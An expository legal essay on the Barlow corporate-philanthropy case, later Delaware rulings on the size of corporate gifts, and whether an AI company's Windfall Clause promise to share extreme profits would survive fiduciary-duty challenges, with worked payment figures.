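# A.P. Smith Manufacturing Co. v. Barlow and the Legality of the AI Windfall Clause

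## What the New Jersey court decided in 1953

In *A.P. Smith Mfg. Co. v. Barlow* (1953), the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed a maker of valves and fire hydrants to give $1,500 to Princeton University over the objections of some shareholders. American lawyers still cite the case on how far directors may spend a company's money on the public good. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) brought it into AI governance, citing it as one of its authorities for the view that an AI company may lawfully promise to donate part of any extreme future profits.

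### Powers and duties

A corporation is a legal person separate from its shareholders. The shareholders elect directors, who run the business with money that mostly belongs to other people. The law therefore gives directors fiduciary duties to act loyally and carefully in the interests of the corporation and its shareholders. A director would breach the duty of loyalty by steering a contract at an inflated price to a relative's firm, and the duty of care by approving a merger without reading the terms.

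Under the business judgment rule, courts let a decision stand, without judging whether it was wise, if the directors meet three conditions. They must have no personal interest in the matter, be as well informed as they reasonably believe the circumstances require, and rationally believe that the decision serves the company. O'Keefe and colleagues quote these conditions from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes restatements of American law. The usual justification for the rule is that directors who feared being judged in hindsight would avoid risks that shareholders, on balance, want them to take.

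Whether a corporation has the legal power to act is a separate question from whether its directors have met their duties. Its charter and the statutes of its home state list its powers, and courts add implied or incidental powers that help it carry on its stated business. An act outside all of these powers is ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers," and an act within them is intra vires. A company may have the power to buy land, but its directors may still breach their duty by buying the land from themselves at twice its value. A gift that the company has no power to make is ultra vires even if the directors acted honestly. Werbelow (1954) pointed out in a Michigan Law Review note on the case, *Corporations-Ultra Vires Acts-Gifts to Educational Institutions*, that directors were personally liable for ultra vires acts, so bad legal advice about a donation could bring a director "financial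 disaster."

The dispute in Barlow was over power. Nobody accused the directors of disloyalty or carelessness.

### The gift and the lawsuit

The A.P. Smith Manufacturing Company, founded in 1896, made valves, hydrants and special equipment, mainly for the water and gas industries. It had about 300 employees and a plant in East Orange and Bloomfield, New Jersey. It gave regularly to the local community chest, a pooled charity fund, and had occasionally given to two nearby colleges. On July 24, 1951, its board resolved that joining that year's Annual Giving to Princeton was in the corporation's best interests, and set aside $1,500 towards the university's maintenance.

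A.P. Smith's gift to Princeton interested other universities because it came without conditions. *Princeton's Test Case on Corporation Gifts*, published in the Harvard Crimson in May 1952, reported that most corporate gifts to Harvard were earmarked, chiefly for scientific research. Inflation was reducing the value of endowments, and the university wanted money it could spend as it chose. Companies could already take a tax deduction for gifts of up to five percent of their income, but they were giving only about a fifth of that amount. The article predicted that a ruling for A.P. Smith would calm the fear of a shareholder revolt.

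When shareholders questioned the Princeton gift, the company sought a declaratory judgment from the Chancery Division, the New Jersey trial court for such matters. A declaratory judgment settles the parties' rights without ordering anyone to pay or do anything. The company named as defendants Ruth Barlow and four others, who represented the holders of its preferred and common shares. (Time incorrectly reported that the shareholders had brought the suit.) Judge Stein upheld the gift. Because of the issue's public importance, the appeal skipped the intermediate court and went straight to the state's Supreme Court, where Princeton appeared as amicus curiae, a non-party that offers the judges its views. The court heard argument on June 9, 1953 and affirmed 6–0 sixteen days later, in an opinion by Justice Jacobs.

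Prominent witnesses defended the small gift. Hubert O'Brien, the company's president, called it a sound investment. He testified that the public expects companies to support good causes, that those that do earn goodwill and a friendlier setting for their business, and that gifts to liberal arts colleges help secure trained people for administrative jobs. Frank Abrams, chairman of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, thought it bad business to disappoint a reasonable public expectation, or to take the benefits of the economic community while avoiding the ordinary obligations of citizenship. Irving Olds, a former chairman of United States Steel, argued that capitalism owed its survival in good part to private universities, so a business that let them decline was failing its stockholders in the long run. Harold Dodds, the president of Princeton, feared that if state institutions replaced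 private universities, private enterprise in other fields would soon fade as well.

O'Brien described benefits that could come to A.P. Smith in particular, though Jacobs's opinion contains no estimate of the goodwill or recruits the company gained. The benefit Olds and Dodds described would reach every company in the country, including those that gave Princeton nothing, and a single $1,500 gift could do little to bring it about. A determined opponent would have pressed this point, but the shareholders disputed none of the testimony. They also accepted that Princeton and similar institutions were in great need, and that New Jersey's legislature had favored corporate gifts of this kind for more than two decades.

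### The charter and the corporate benefit rule

The shareholders had two legal arguments left. First, they argued that the company's charter did not expressly authorize the gift and that the common law (rules judges have built up case by case) implied no power to make it. Second, they argued that the constitution barred applying New Jersey's statutes expressly authorizing such gifts to the company, because the legislature had passed them long after the company was formed in 1896.

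Jacobs began his discussion of the charter argument with the history of corporations. The earliest business corporations had public as well as private purposes, and their charters often recited the public ones. As incorporation became freely available to any trade, private profit became the accepted aim. This led to the corporate benefit rule, under which directors may give away company money only if the gift benefits the company. Jacobs cited two older cases for the rule. In *Hutton v. West Cork Railway Company* (1883), English judges stopped a railway company that was winding up from voting gratuities to its directors and staff, because a company with no business left could not benefit from the gifts. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Supreme Court of Michigan made Ford pay a large dividend from money that Henry Ford had wanted to keep for expansion and cheaper cars. The court reasoned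 that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders.

Courts had since applied the rule more and more generously. In the leading example, the English case *Evans v. Brunner, Mond & Company* (1921), a chemical company proposed to give £100,000, far more than A.P. Smith gave, to universities and scientific institutions chosen by its directors. The company was always looking for people with scientific training, and the court held that increasing their supply was not too remote a benefit. In *Armstrong Cork Co. v. H.A. Meldrum Co.* (1922), a federal court in New York went a little further, approving gifts to the University of Buffalo and Canisius College. The gifts brought the company advertisement and goodwill, and spared it the prestige it would have lost by refusing when its competitors had already given.

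In all of these cases the judges could identify a benefit to the giver, but Jacobs also found cases in which judges had not looked for one. The Supreme Court of Nebraska wrote in 1924 that it saw no reason why a railroad should not, to a reasonable extent, give money or services to good works. Ten years later the Supreme Court of Oklahoma compared a public utility to an individual, who may give part of his earnings to a worthy cause if he sees fit. But the Oklahoma court said the utility could not raise its rates to recover what it had given away, so the donation had to come out of the owners' money.

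Jacobs then gave a broader justification based on how society had changed. Individuals had once held most of the wealth and supported charities themselves. Corporations now held most of it, heavy taxes had reduced what individuals could give, and the public had turned to companies to make up the difference. Jacobs put corporate giving at over $300 million a year, with more than $60 million going to universities and other educational institutions. Companies had given to help the country survive two world wars and to relieve the unemployed in the 1930s, and they now faced new threats from abroad, by which he plainly meant the Cold War. He concluded that modern conditions require corporations to "acknowledge and discharge social as well as private responsibilities" as members of their communities. On that basis, the court readily found an incidental power to support academic institutions "within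 reasonable limits."

Jacobs's opinion cites Merrick Dodd, a law professor who in 1932 asked for whom corporate managers are trustees and wrote favorably of gifts to the communities where companies do business. It also cites a book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means on the shift of economic power to large corporations. Berle disagreed with Dodd on the main question, arguing that managers should answer to shareholders alone, and the court sided with Dodd on this point.

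Jacobs added that gifts like this one would also satisfy the corporate benefit rule because they benefit the company, and that the benefit could, if necessary, be seen as the "actual survival of the corporation in a free enterprise system." The testimony of Olds and Dodds supported this argument. Werbelow objected that the court had stretched the rule until it was no limit at all, and the objection seems right. The judges in Evans had at least asked what the chemical company would get, but if helping to preserve free enterprise counts as a benefit to the donor, a gift to almost any respectable private institution will pass.

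*Donations for More than Just Diplomas* (Shermer 2018), a history of the business campaign for private universities, attributes to the ruling a passage that calls corporate wealth the only hope for the survival of privately supported colleges. The passage does not appear in the Supreme Court's opinion. It probably comes from Judge Stein's trial court opinion, which Jacobs praised as well reasoned but which carries less authority.

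### Old companies and new statutes

A 1930 New Jersey statute allowed any corporation to spend money on community funds and on charitable or benevolent bodies, in whatever amounts its directors thought expedient and likely to protect the company's interests. A fuller 1950 statute declared it the state's public policy to encourage gifts to educational, scientific, charitable and similar institutions, and expressly empowered companies to contribute "reasonable sums." The legislature specified that the new act should not narrow any power companies already had. By 1953, twenty-nine states had legislation on corporate giving.

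The shareholders' constitutional argument was more serious than it may sound today. American courts had long treated a corporate charter as a contract, and the United States Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. States responded by reserving the power to change the charters they granted. New Jersey did so by statute in 1846, fifty years before A.P. Smith existed, and in its constitution in 1875. But the shareholders could point to *Zabriskie v. Hackensack and New York Railroad Company* (1867), in which a single stockholder stopped a railroad from extending its line even though a later law permitted the extension. The New Jersey court in that case held that the reserved power covered only the contract between the state and the company, not the contract among the stockholders about what business their money would go into.

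Jacobs did not overrule Zabriskie, but he called it unfortunate that the earlier judges had not considered whether letting one holdout block a company's normal growth harmed the public interest. Later New Jersey courts had allowed the state to use its reserved power to change the contract among stockholders where the public interest required it. They had upheld a law that made mandatory dividends discretionary and another that allowed a bank merger. Four years before Barlow, the court had applied a 1938 law to dissolve a deadlocked company formed in 1916. The United States Supreme Court had also let states impose new voting rules on existing companies, and had let New Jersey require its street railways to carry police officers for free.

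If a later law could end a company altogether, it could clearly allow the company to make small charitable gifts. Jacobs stressed that the statutes took little from shareholders, since they did not compel any company to give and did not change corporate objectives. The court had already found that companies had the power to give at common law, so it described the statutes as merely "helpful and confirmatory declarations" with some safeguards attached. The United States Supreme Court later dismissed an appeal from the decision.

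### The limits on the gift

Those safeguards were fairly strict. Under the 1950 statute, a company needed stockholders to authorize, at a meeting, any giving above 1% of its capital and surplus (roughly, what shareholders have paid in plus the profits the company has kept). The threshold in the 1930 statute was 1% of capital stock, later changed to capital and surplus. Above it, the directors had to give ten days' notice, and they needed a vote only if holders of more than a quarter of the stock objected in writing. The 1950 statute also barred gifts to any institution that owned more than 10% of the donor's voting stock, which removed one way for a controlling owner to pay itself. The $1,500 gift would reach the 1% ceiling only at a company with capital and surplus of $150,000 or less, and the court found it well within the statutory limits.

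Jacobs then listed what made this donation acceptable. It was modest and voluntary, and it went to a preeminent university. The directors reasonably believed that it would aid the public welfare and advance the company's interests, both as a private business and as part of its community. There was no suggestion that they had given indiscriminately, or to a "pet charity" of their own "in furtherance of personal rather than corporate ends."

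In its remark about pet charities, the court was noting that nobody had raised the issue, though later lawyers have quoted the remark as though it were a test. The court did not examine the directors' ties to Princeton or say how close a tie would have to be to invalidate a gift.

### A friendly suit

O'Keefe and colleagues state in an endnote, relying on a 1997 article by Hayden Smith, that Barlow was a friendly suit, as was a 1958 Utah case about the Union Pacific Railroad. In a friendly suit, the two sides cooperate to bring a question before a court because both want it answered. Smith was well placed to know about these cases, having written an earlier study of corporate giving for the Council for Financial Aid to Education, the main organization behind the postwar drive for company gifts to universities (Hall 1997, *Business Giving and Social Investment in the United States, 1790-1995*).

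The council also had links to the trial. According to Shermer, the Ford, Carnegie, Rockefeller and Sloan foundations set it up in 1952, and executives soon used it to oppose the growth of state and federal spending on higher education. Shermer says Abrams and Olds helped lead that effort. The Nation's *If You Fund the Research, You Can Shape the World* describes an earlier project, dating to the mid-1940s, in which Abrams and Earl Newsom, a public relations adviser, sought to put Standard Oil money into universities and promote free enterprise there. Hall credits liberal policymakers and nonprofit leaders with promoting corporate giving, and lists litigation among their methods.

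None of this shows who arranged the case. The board approved the gift in July 1951, before the council existed, so the council cannot have planned it, though its future leaders may have. Shermer describes how business leaders used the ruling but does not say who started the suit. Still, there is strong circumstantial evidence that the case was arranged. The heads of two of the largest companies in America testified about a $1,500 gift from a hydrant maker, which was unusual, and Harvard's student newspaper called the case a test case a year before the judgment.

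There is some evidence on the other side. The shareholders had their own counsel, who raised a constitutional argument supported by precedent and carried the case through an appeal. The appeal is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who want a precedent want it from the highest court they can reach. The company's decision to sue first also has an innocent explanation. Directors were personally liable for ultra vires gifts, so seeking a declaratory judgment was the prudent way to find out whether the gift was lawful. Werbelow recommended it to other boards with doubtful donations for that reason.

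The judgment is binding in New Jersey even though the suit was friendly. In other states it is only persuasive authority, and its weight depends on how well the arguments were tested. The court considered authorities on both sides of the legal questions, which were whether the common law implies a corporate power to give and whether a statute can apply to a company formed before it was passed. But the court heard only one side on the facts. No witness denied that gifts to Princeton help a company that makes valves, so the case is poor evidence that they do.

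### Narrow holding, wide language

A court's holding is the part of its opinion needed to decide the dispute, and only the holding binds later judges. Werbelow found the basis of the decision "not entirely clear," because the court relied on both the common law and the statutes, and thought the New Jersey statute alone would have been enough. On this view, judges in states without such a statute were unlikely to follow the court in loosening the corporate benefit rule. The safest reading of the holding is therefore that a New Jersey company had the power to make a small, voluntary gift to an established university, within statutory limits, if its directors reasonably believed the gift served both the public and the company.

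The passages on social responsibility go much further, and they made the case famous. *Fireplug Funding for Princeton* (2023), a chapter in the legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge's book *The Profit Motive*, treats Barlow as the seminal case on directors' fiduciary duties concerning profit and philanthropy. That fairly describes how lawyers came to use the case, but the shareholders of 1953 had asked only whether the company could give at all. The court did not have to decide how much loyal and careful directors may give away.

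## How large a gift Delaware directors may make

For most large American companies, Delaware law determines how much loyal and careful directors may give away. The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the company has its offices. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. The state offers extensive precedent and a specialist trial court, the Court of Chancery, whose judges hear corporate cases without a jury. Barlow is a New Jersey decision and does not bind those judges, but one of them drew on it in 1969.

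By then, section 122(9) of Delaware's corporation law had settled the point the New Jersey shareholders disputed, by giving every Delaware corporation the power to make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes." The section sets no maximum and, unlike the New Jersey act of 1950, requires no shareholder vote on large gifts. Open Casebook's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, a teaching text, points out that corporate giving still has limits under such a statute. A Delaware shareholder who objects to a gift therefore has to challenge the directors' conduct or the size of the gift.

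### Theodora and the reasonableness limit

The 1969 case arose from a divorce. According to LexPlug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*, a case summary for law students, Girard Henderson controlled Alexander Dawson, Inc., a personal holding company, meaning one that mainly holds investments for a few owners. His former wife held a minority stake through her own company, Theodora Holding. In December 1967 Henderson had Alexander Dawson give stock worth about $528,000 to the Alexander Dawson Foundation, which planned a camp for underprivileged boys. The board had not agreed when he first proposed the gift, so he cut the board from eight members to three, who approved it. Theodora Holding then sued.

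This looked much more like a pet charity than Princeton did. Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, another student summary, adds that Henderson had caused the company to give to the same foundation for years. Vice Chancellor Marvel upheld the gift anyway, quoting Barlow's remark about pet charities. He read section 122(9) as authorizing any reasonable gift and took the federal tax rules on corporate giving as a "helpful guide" to what is reasonable. Those rules still capped the deduction at 5% of income, and the gift was less than 3% of Alexander Dawson's income of about $19.1 million that year.

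Marvel also considered the gift's cost to the owners, which the tax rules for holding companies reduced to less than $80,000, or about fifteen cents for each dollar given. He weighed this cost against a very general benefit, that charity of this kind helps to justify large private fortunes and so serves wealthy shareholders in the long run. Irving Olds had made much the same argument for the gift to Princeton. The benefit test was so loose that only the amount restrained the directors, and in this case the amount was small.

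### Occidental's museum

Occidental Petroleum tested the limit further when it paid for a museum to house the art of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. Justice Holland (1991) recounted the history in *Kahn v. Sullivan*, writing for the Supreme Court of Delaware. Hammer and his foundation owned paintings, drawings and a Leonardo manuscript, together worth $300 million to $400 million. For about twenty years he had said he would leave the collection to the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, and in 1982 Occidental spent $2 million on the museum's Hammer wing. Talks with the museum failed, and in January 1988 Hammer decided to create his own museum.

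Occidental agreed to build the museum next to the company's headquarters. The plan included about $50 million of construction, a rent-free lease for thirty years, and an annuity costing an estimated $35.6 million to pay for the museum's early operations. After thirty years, the museum would have an option to buy its building, the garage and Occidental's headquarters for $55 million. In return, the company would get publicity, seats on the museum's board and the right to use the building. The museum would be named after Hammer.

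A committee of eight outside directors approved the plan. They had a 96-page memorandum from a law firm that also represented Hammer personally. The committee hired independent lawyers only in August 1989, after it had voted for the museum in February and July. Objecting shareholders said that at least four of the eight had close ties to Hammer. One had been an Occidental executive, and another was a senior partner in a law firm that earned a substantial part of its income from the company. The Court of Chancery found no evidence that Hammer or anyone else dominated the committee, and thought it highly probable that the business judgment rule would protect the committee's decision.

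Nobody settled how large the gift was. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, one brief in the appeal gave the figure as 7% of Occidental's net income, while the objector Alan Kahn's brief gave it as 15% to 17%. The construction budget and the annuity together came to about $86 million, or 15% of the company's 1988 pre-tax earnings of $574 million. That overstates the share given in any one year, because the spending was spread out and some of it paid for a garage for Occidental's own use. The yardstick from Theodora was the ceiling on the tax deduction, which Congress had by then raised to 10%. The difference mattered because the gift was within that ceiling at 7% but well above it at 15%.

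The Court of Chancery found the gift within the range of reasonableness after considering Occidental's net worth and tax benefits as well as its income. The gift looks much smaller against net worth than against income, because Occidental had $20 billion of assets and was spending less than half of one percent of them. But the court did not say how much weight each measure should carry, so the case does not show whether a gift above the deductible amount can be reasonable.

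The case is also weak authority because no court ever tried the claims against the directors. One group of shareholders had agreed to settle, others objected, and the Court of Chancery had to decide whether the settlement was fair. To do that, a judge weighs the estimated strength of the claims against what the shareholders will get for giving them up. The court thought it "reasonably probable" that the claim of waste would fail. It approved the settlement but called the benefits "meager", doubted that putting Occidental's name on the building was worth $10 million to the company, and remarked that as a shareholder it might have voted for new directors. The Supreme Court then asked only whether the lower court had abused its discretion. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the settlement but also write that the courts "upheld" the gift, which goes further than either court did.

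Kahn is stronger on the legal test. Holland wrote that the Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Chancery that a gift must be reasonable and that the tax code is a helpful guide. Delaware therefore has a settled test but very little case law on how large a gift can be before it is unreasonable.

Shareholders have found such claims hard to win. William Prickett, the lawyer who settled the Occidental case, had earlier won *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known Delaware decision against directors for carelessness. He told the court that proving carelessness or waste over a charitable contribution would be extremely difficult. He had reason to favor his clients' settlement, which allowed up to $1.4 million in legal fees, but O'Keefe and colleagues' research supports him. They found that no American court had struck down a company's philanthropy in any modern challenge. However, they found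 only a handful of challenges, and one concerned the Chicago Cubs' refusal to play baseball at night, not a donation.

Directors' personal ties to the recipient can still create legal problems. After Kahn, a gift to a charity the chief executive favors is probably acceptable. The legal scholar Joseph Leahy, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, asked what could count as a pet charity if a museum for the chief executive's own art did not. But Delaware judges have held in other settings that a director who works for a nonprofit is not independent of its major donors. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that a director who approved a gift to his own employer would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Courts have not, however, treated an unpaid seat on a charity's board as a personal benefit. A company promising its profits to a new foundation should therefore keep any director employed by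 the foundation from voting on the promise.

### The tax yardstick today

Congress changed the guide in 2025. The ceiling is still 10% of taxable income, but for tax years beginning after December 31, 2025, a corporation can deduct only the part of its gifts above 1% of taxable income. A company with $1 billion of taxable income that gives $8 million now deducts nothing. If it gives $100 million, it deducts $90 million. A corporation can carry gifts above the ceiling forward for up to five years.

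The floor affects ordinary corporate giving more than very large gifts. A typical Fortune 500 company gives about 1% of its pre-tax earnings, according to figures that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, so many companies will lose most or all of their deduction. It would be strange for a court to find that small gifts had become unreasonable. But Marvel considered the after-tax cost to shareholders in Theodora, and the floor raises that cost. For the company with $1 billion of income, losing the deduction on the first $10 million costs $2.1 million at the current 21% tax rate.

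The 10% limit on tax-deductible gifts has always been a rough guide to how much directors may give. Congress set it to limit lost tax revenue, which has little to do with what directors owe shareholders. It also works badly for a young company with large assets and no profits, which can deduct nothing because it has no taxable income. Few judges would call a $10,000 gift from such a company to a local school a breach of duty. A court would have to look instead at the company's assets or expected earnings, as the Court of Chancery looked at Occidental's net worth. A Windfall Clause raises the opposite problem, because a payment that fell due could far exceed 10% of income. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company makes it.

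### Cases on shareholder value

A shareholder challenging a very large gift would probably rely on *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, the classified-ads website, and ran it largely as a free community service. eBay bought 28.4% of the shares in 2004 and later started a competing site. In 2008, acting as directors, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted three measures against eBay. They staggered the terms of the board so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own. They adopted a poison pill, a plan that makes it prohibitively expensive for a shareholder to buy more stock. They also issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's holding to 24.9%, below the 25% it needed to elect one of three directors.

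Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to protect the company's culture from eBay after they were gone. Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, called the case the first Delaware ruling on whether protecting a culture, apart from any effort to promote shareholder value, could justify such a plan. Chancellor Chandler held that it could not. He wrote that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders, and that "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He added that a company like craigslist is not a proper vehicle for purely philanthropic ends when other shareholders want a return. The court canceled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

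In the opinion, Chandler applied a different standard to each of the three measures. Because directors can use a pill to keep themselves in power, he required them to show that it was a reasonable way to serve a proper corporate aim. He reviewed the share issue more strictly still, since the two men stood on both sides of it. He applied the ordinary business judgment rule to the staggered board, and a court would normally start from the same rule for a gift by disinterested directors. Many commentators have taken the decision to mean that maximizing shareholder wealth is the only lawful aim of a for-profit company, according to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), but that reading gives too little weight to the kind of act in dispute.

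Newmark and Buckmaster's own defense hurt them most. They did not argue that the culture would eventually make money for shareholders, and Chandler said that concern for other people must at some point lead to value for stockholders. Directors who promise money to charity can usually meet that requirement by explaining how the promise will help the company recruit staff or deal with governments. Open Casebook notes that a board has more freedom in deciding how to serve its shareholders when it plans over a longer period. But the directors must believe their explanation. If an AI company told the public it was giving up profits purely for humanity's sake, but told a court that the promise was good business, a hostile lawyer could easily question whether the directors believed the business explanation.

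*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) ruled out another defense of a gift, that it helps shareholders' other investments. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio, argued that most of Meta's shareholders were also diversified, so its directors should consider the harm its business did to the rest of the economy and therefore to those shareholders' other investments. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company and need not manage it for the good of everything else the shareholders own.

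A similar argument could support a Windfall Clause. Shareholders with investments across the whole economy might gain more from a stable society than they lose in dividends from one AI company. After McRitchie, directors have no duty to reason this way, and they would be unwise to justify a gift by this argument alone. The decision still lets them consider harm outside the company when it affects the company itself, such as by provoking new taxes or regulation. A gift justified by its benefit to the directors' own company is therefore compatible with both cases.

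### Public benefit corporations

Delaware also allows public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name one or more public benefits in their charters. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefits, so they do not have to justify every act by its return to shareholders. The law treats directors as having met this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

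Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating business. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was a "capped-profit" partnership under a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganized its operating business as OpenAI Group PBC, which a nonprofit foundation controls. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A promise to share extreme profits fits either purpose fairly easily.

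eBay limits the directors of these companies far less, because anyone who buys the shares accepts that the directors will weigh other interests. Shareholders also can't sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests unless they together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

The directors of a public benefit corporation must still weigh the shareholders' financial interests. The statute also leaves section 122(9) in place, along with the reasonableness limit that judges have read into it. A court would probably allow larger gifts from a company that exists partly to do good, but directors who promised away nearly all of the company's future profits would still be taking a legal risk.

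### Shareholder votes and charter terms

A board could reduce the risk by asking the shareholders first. If a majority of disinterested shareholders approve a gift after full disclosure, a later complaint about the directors' care or loyalty becomes much harder to sustain. But in *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979), the Supreme Court of Delaware distinguished acts that a majority can ratify from gifts or waste of corporate assets, which need unanimous consent. A shareholder who voted no could therefore still argue that the promise was too large. A start-up with a dozen investors might get unanimous consent, but a listed company almost certainly could not.

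Putting the promise in the charter gives stronger protection because investors who buy shares afterward know the terms. eBay, by contrast, bought into an ordinary for-profit company and could expect to be treated accordingly. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that a charter's statement of purpose can help a benefit corporation create and coordinate commitments. An existing company can amend its charter, or become a public benefit corporation, if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it.

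It is less certain how far an ordinary corporation's charter can override shareholder value, because charter terms must not conflict with Delaware law. The safest arrangement would be a public benefit corporation whose charter names sharing AI profits as one of its purposes and sets out the windfall function, which specifies how much the company owes at each level of profit. If the company adopted those terms before selling shares to outsiders, later investors would have little basis for claiming that the directors had given away money promised to investors.

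## The argument that a Windfall Clause is lawful

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Researchers there liked the idea of AI companies promising to share enormous profits, but did not pursue it because they doubted that directors could agree to it without breaching their fiduciary duties. In the summer of 2018 they gave the legal question to an intern, Cullen O'Keefe, as he later recounted in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). O'Keefe concluded that the promise was lawful, and did not think it "a particularly hard case."

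### What a signatory would owe

The company making the promise (the signatory) would pay a distributor, a body set up to spend the money for the common good. The amount would depend on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues offer an illustrative windfall function that works like income tax brackets. The signatory would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues treat 1% of GWP as the start of a windfall.

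In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, more than Americans gave to all charities in 2018.

That is still only 9.8% of the company's profit, because the 20% rate applies only to profits above 1% of GWP. A company whose profit is *p* percent of GWP, with *p* between 1 and 10, owes 0.009 + 0.2(*p* − 1) percent of GWP. The amount owed reaches a tenth of profit when *p* is 1.91. The table uses a GWP of roughly $117 trillion, about the figure for 2025.

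| Profit as a share of GWP | Profit in dollars | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $117 billion | nothing | 0% |
| 1% | $1.17 trillion | $10.5 billion | 0.9% |
| 1.91% | $2.23 trillion | $223 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $5.85 trillion | $947 billion | 16.2% |
| 10% | $11.7 trillion | $2.12 trillion | 18.1% |

Under this function, payments exceed the 10% tax ceiling that guides Delaware judges only once profits pass about 1.91% of GWP, and the $5 trillion company falls just short of that. This threshold is approximate because the ceiling applies to taxable income, which differs from reported profit. A signatory could therefore earn a very large windfall and still defend each year's payment as within the ceiling. The argument about expected cost matters most for profits above the threshold.

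### The premises and their authorities

The argument has four premises:

- Directors may give away company money if the company benefits.
- Courts judge a decision by what the directors could know when they made it.
- On the day of signing, the expected cost is small. Expected cost means the cost if the promise falls due, multiplied by the chance that it does and discounted for delay.
- The company gets something real in return, such as goodwill, easier recruitment and lower political risk.

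If all four hold, informed directors with no personal stake could rationally believe that the promise serves the company, and the business judgment rule protects their decision to sign.

Barlow supports only the premise about corporate benefit, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite it only in endnotes. Endnote 122 cites it, along with Theodora and Kahn, for the statement that courts have upheld corporate giving because donating benefits the company. The statement and its three citations come from a 1997 article by the law professor Jill Fisch. Endnote 134 includes Barlow among the modern challenges to corporate giving, none of which succeeded. Endnote 137 quotes the Barlow court's remark about pet charities as an influential statement that later courts have apparently not followed. In a shorter conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues kept only the citation on corporate benefit.

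In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that courts had upheld corporate giving in all seven cases, but endnote 134 lists six. They are the two friendly suits, the Chicago Cubs case, Theodora, the Kahn settlement, and *Kelly v. Bell* (1970), in which a Delaware court upheld a company's voluntary payments to a county government. None of the six involved a promise to pay only if profits became enormous.

*In re Tyson Foods* (2007) is the best authority in the endnotes for the rule that courts judge a promise as of the day of signing. Considering benefits that Tyson owed to a consultant's wife after his death, the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that, even if shareholders attacked the payment as waste, the relevant figure would be the cost of the risk when the company signed the contract, not what it eventually paid. The court was answering a hypothetical argument, so the remark does not bind later judges.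 But it concerns a payment that depended on an uncertain event, and it fits the usual justification for the business judgment rule. The other cases in the same endnote are about valuing securities and measuring contract damages.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a similar answer in the Cayman Islands, where Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are incorporated and courts also defer to directors who act in good faith. China's company law goes further and requires companies to "bear social responsibilities," though none of the six authors is an expert in Chinese law. For England, the online analysis *England & Wales & Windfalls* lists a breach of directors' duties among the risks that do not cause concern.

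### The comparison with stock options

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. In 2005, a year when investors had valued the whole company at about $100 million, Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options at six cents a share. He used them to buy 60 million shares in 2012 and another 60 million in 2013, gaining more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but a court would ask what the options were worth in 2005. O'Keefe and colleagues put that value at zero because the option price equaled the share price. The true value was higher, because Zuckerberg could still buy at the 2005 price years later if the shares rose.

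The comparison between stock options and the Windfall Clause is sound on timing, and both cost shareholders a lot only after the shareholders have done very well. But employees accept options as part of their pay for their work, and the options give them a reason to make the company succeed because they become valuable only if the company does. A distributor does no work for the signatory and has no part in earning the windfall. The return on a Windfall Clause has to come from engineers, customers and governments, none of whom has promised anything.

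O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a version in which the distributor receives shares once profits pass a threshold. This version would look more like an option grant, but the company would still not be paying for anyone's labor. The comparison therefore shows that a large eventual payout does not make a promise unlawful, but not that the company gets enough in return.

### What the promise costs on the day of signing

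To estimate the cost, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit in 2060, after which it would owe $488.12 billion a year forever. They discount at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies. At that rate, the promise would cost $64.9 billion in 2019 if the windfall were certain, and $649 million at a 1% chance.

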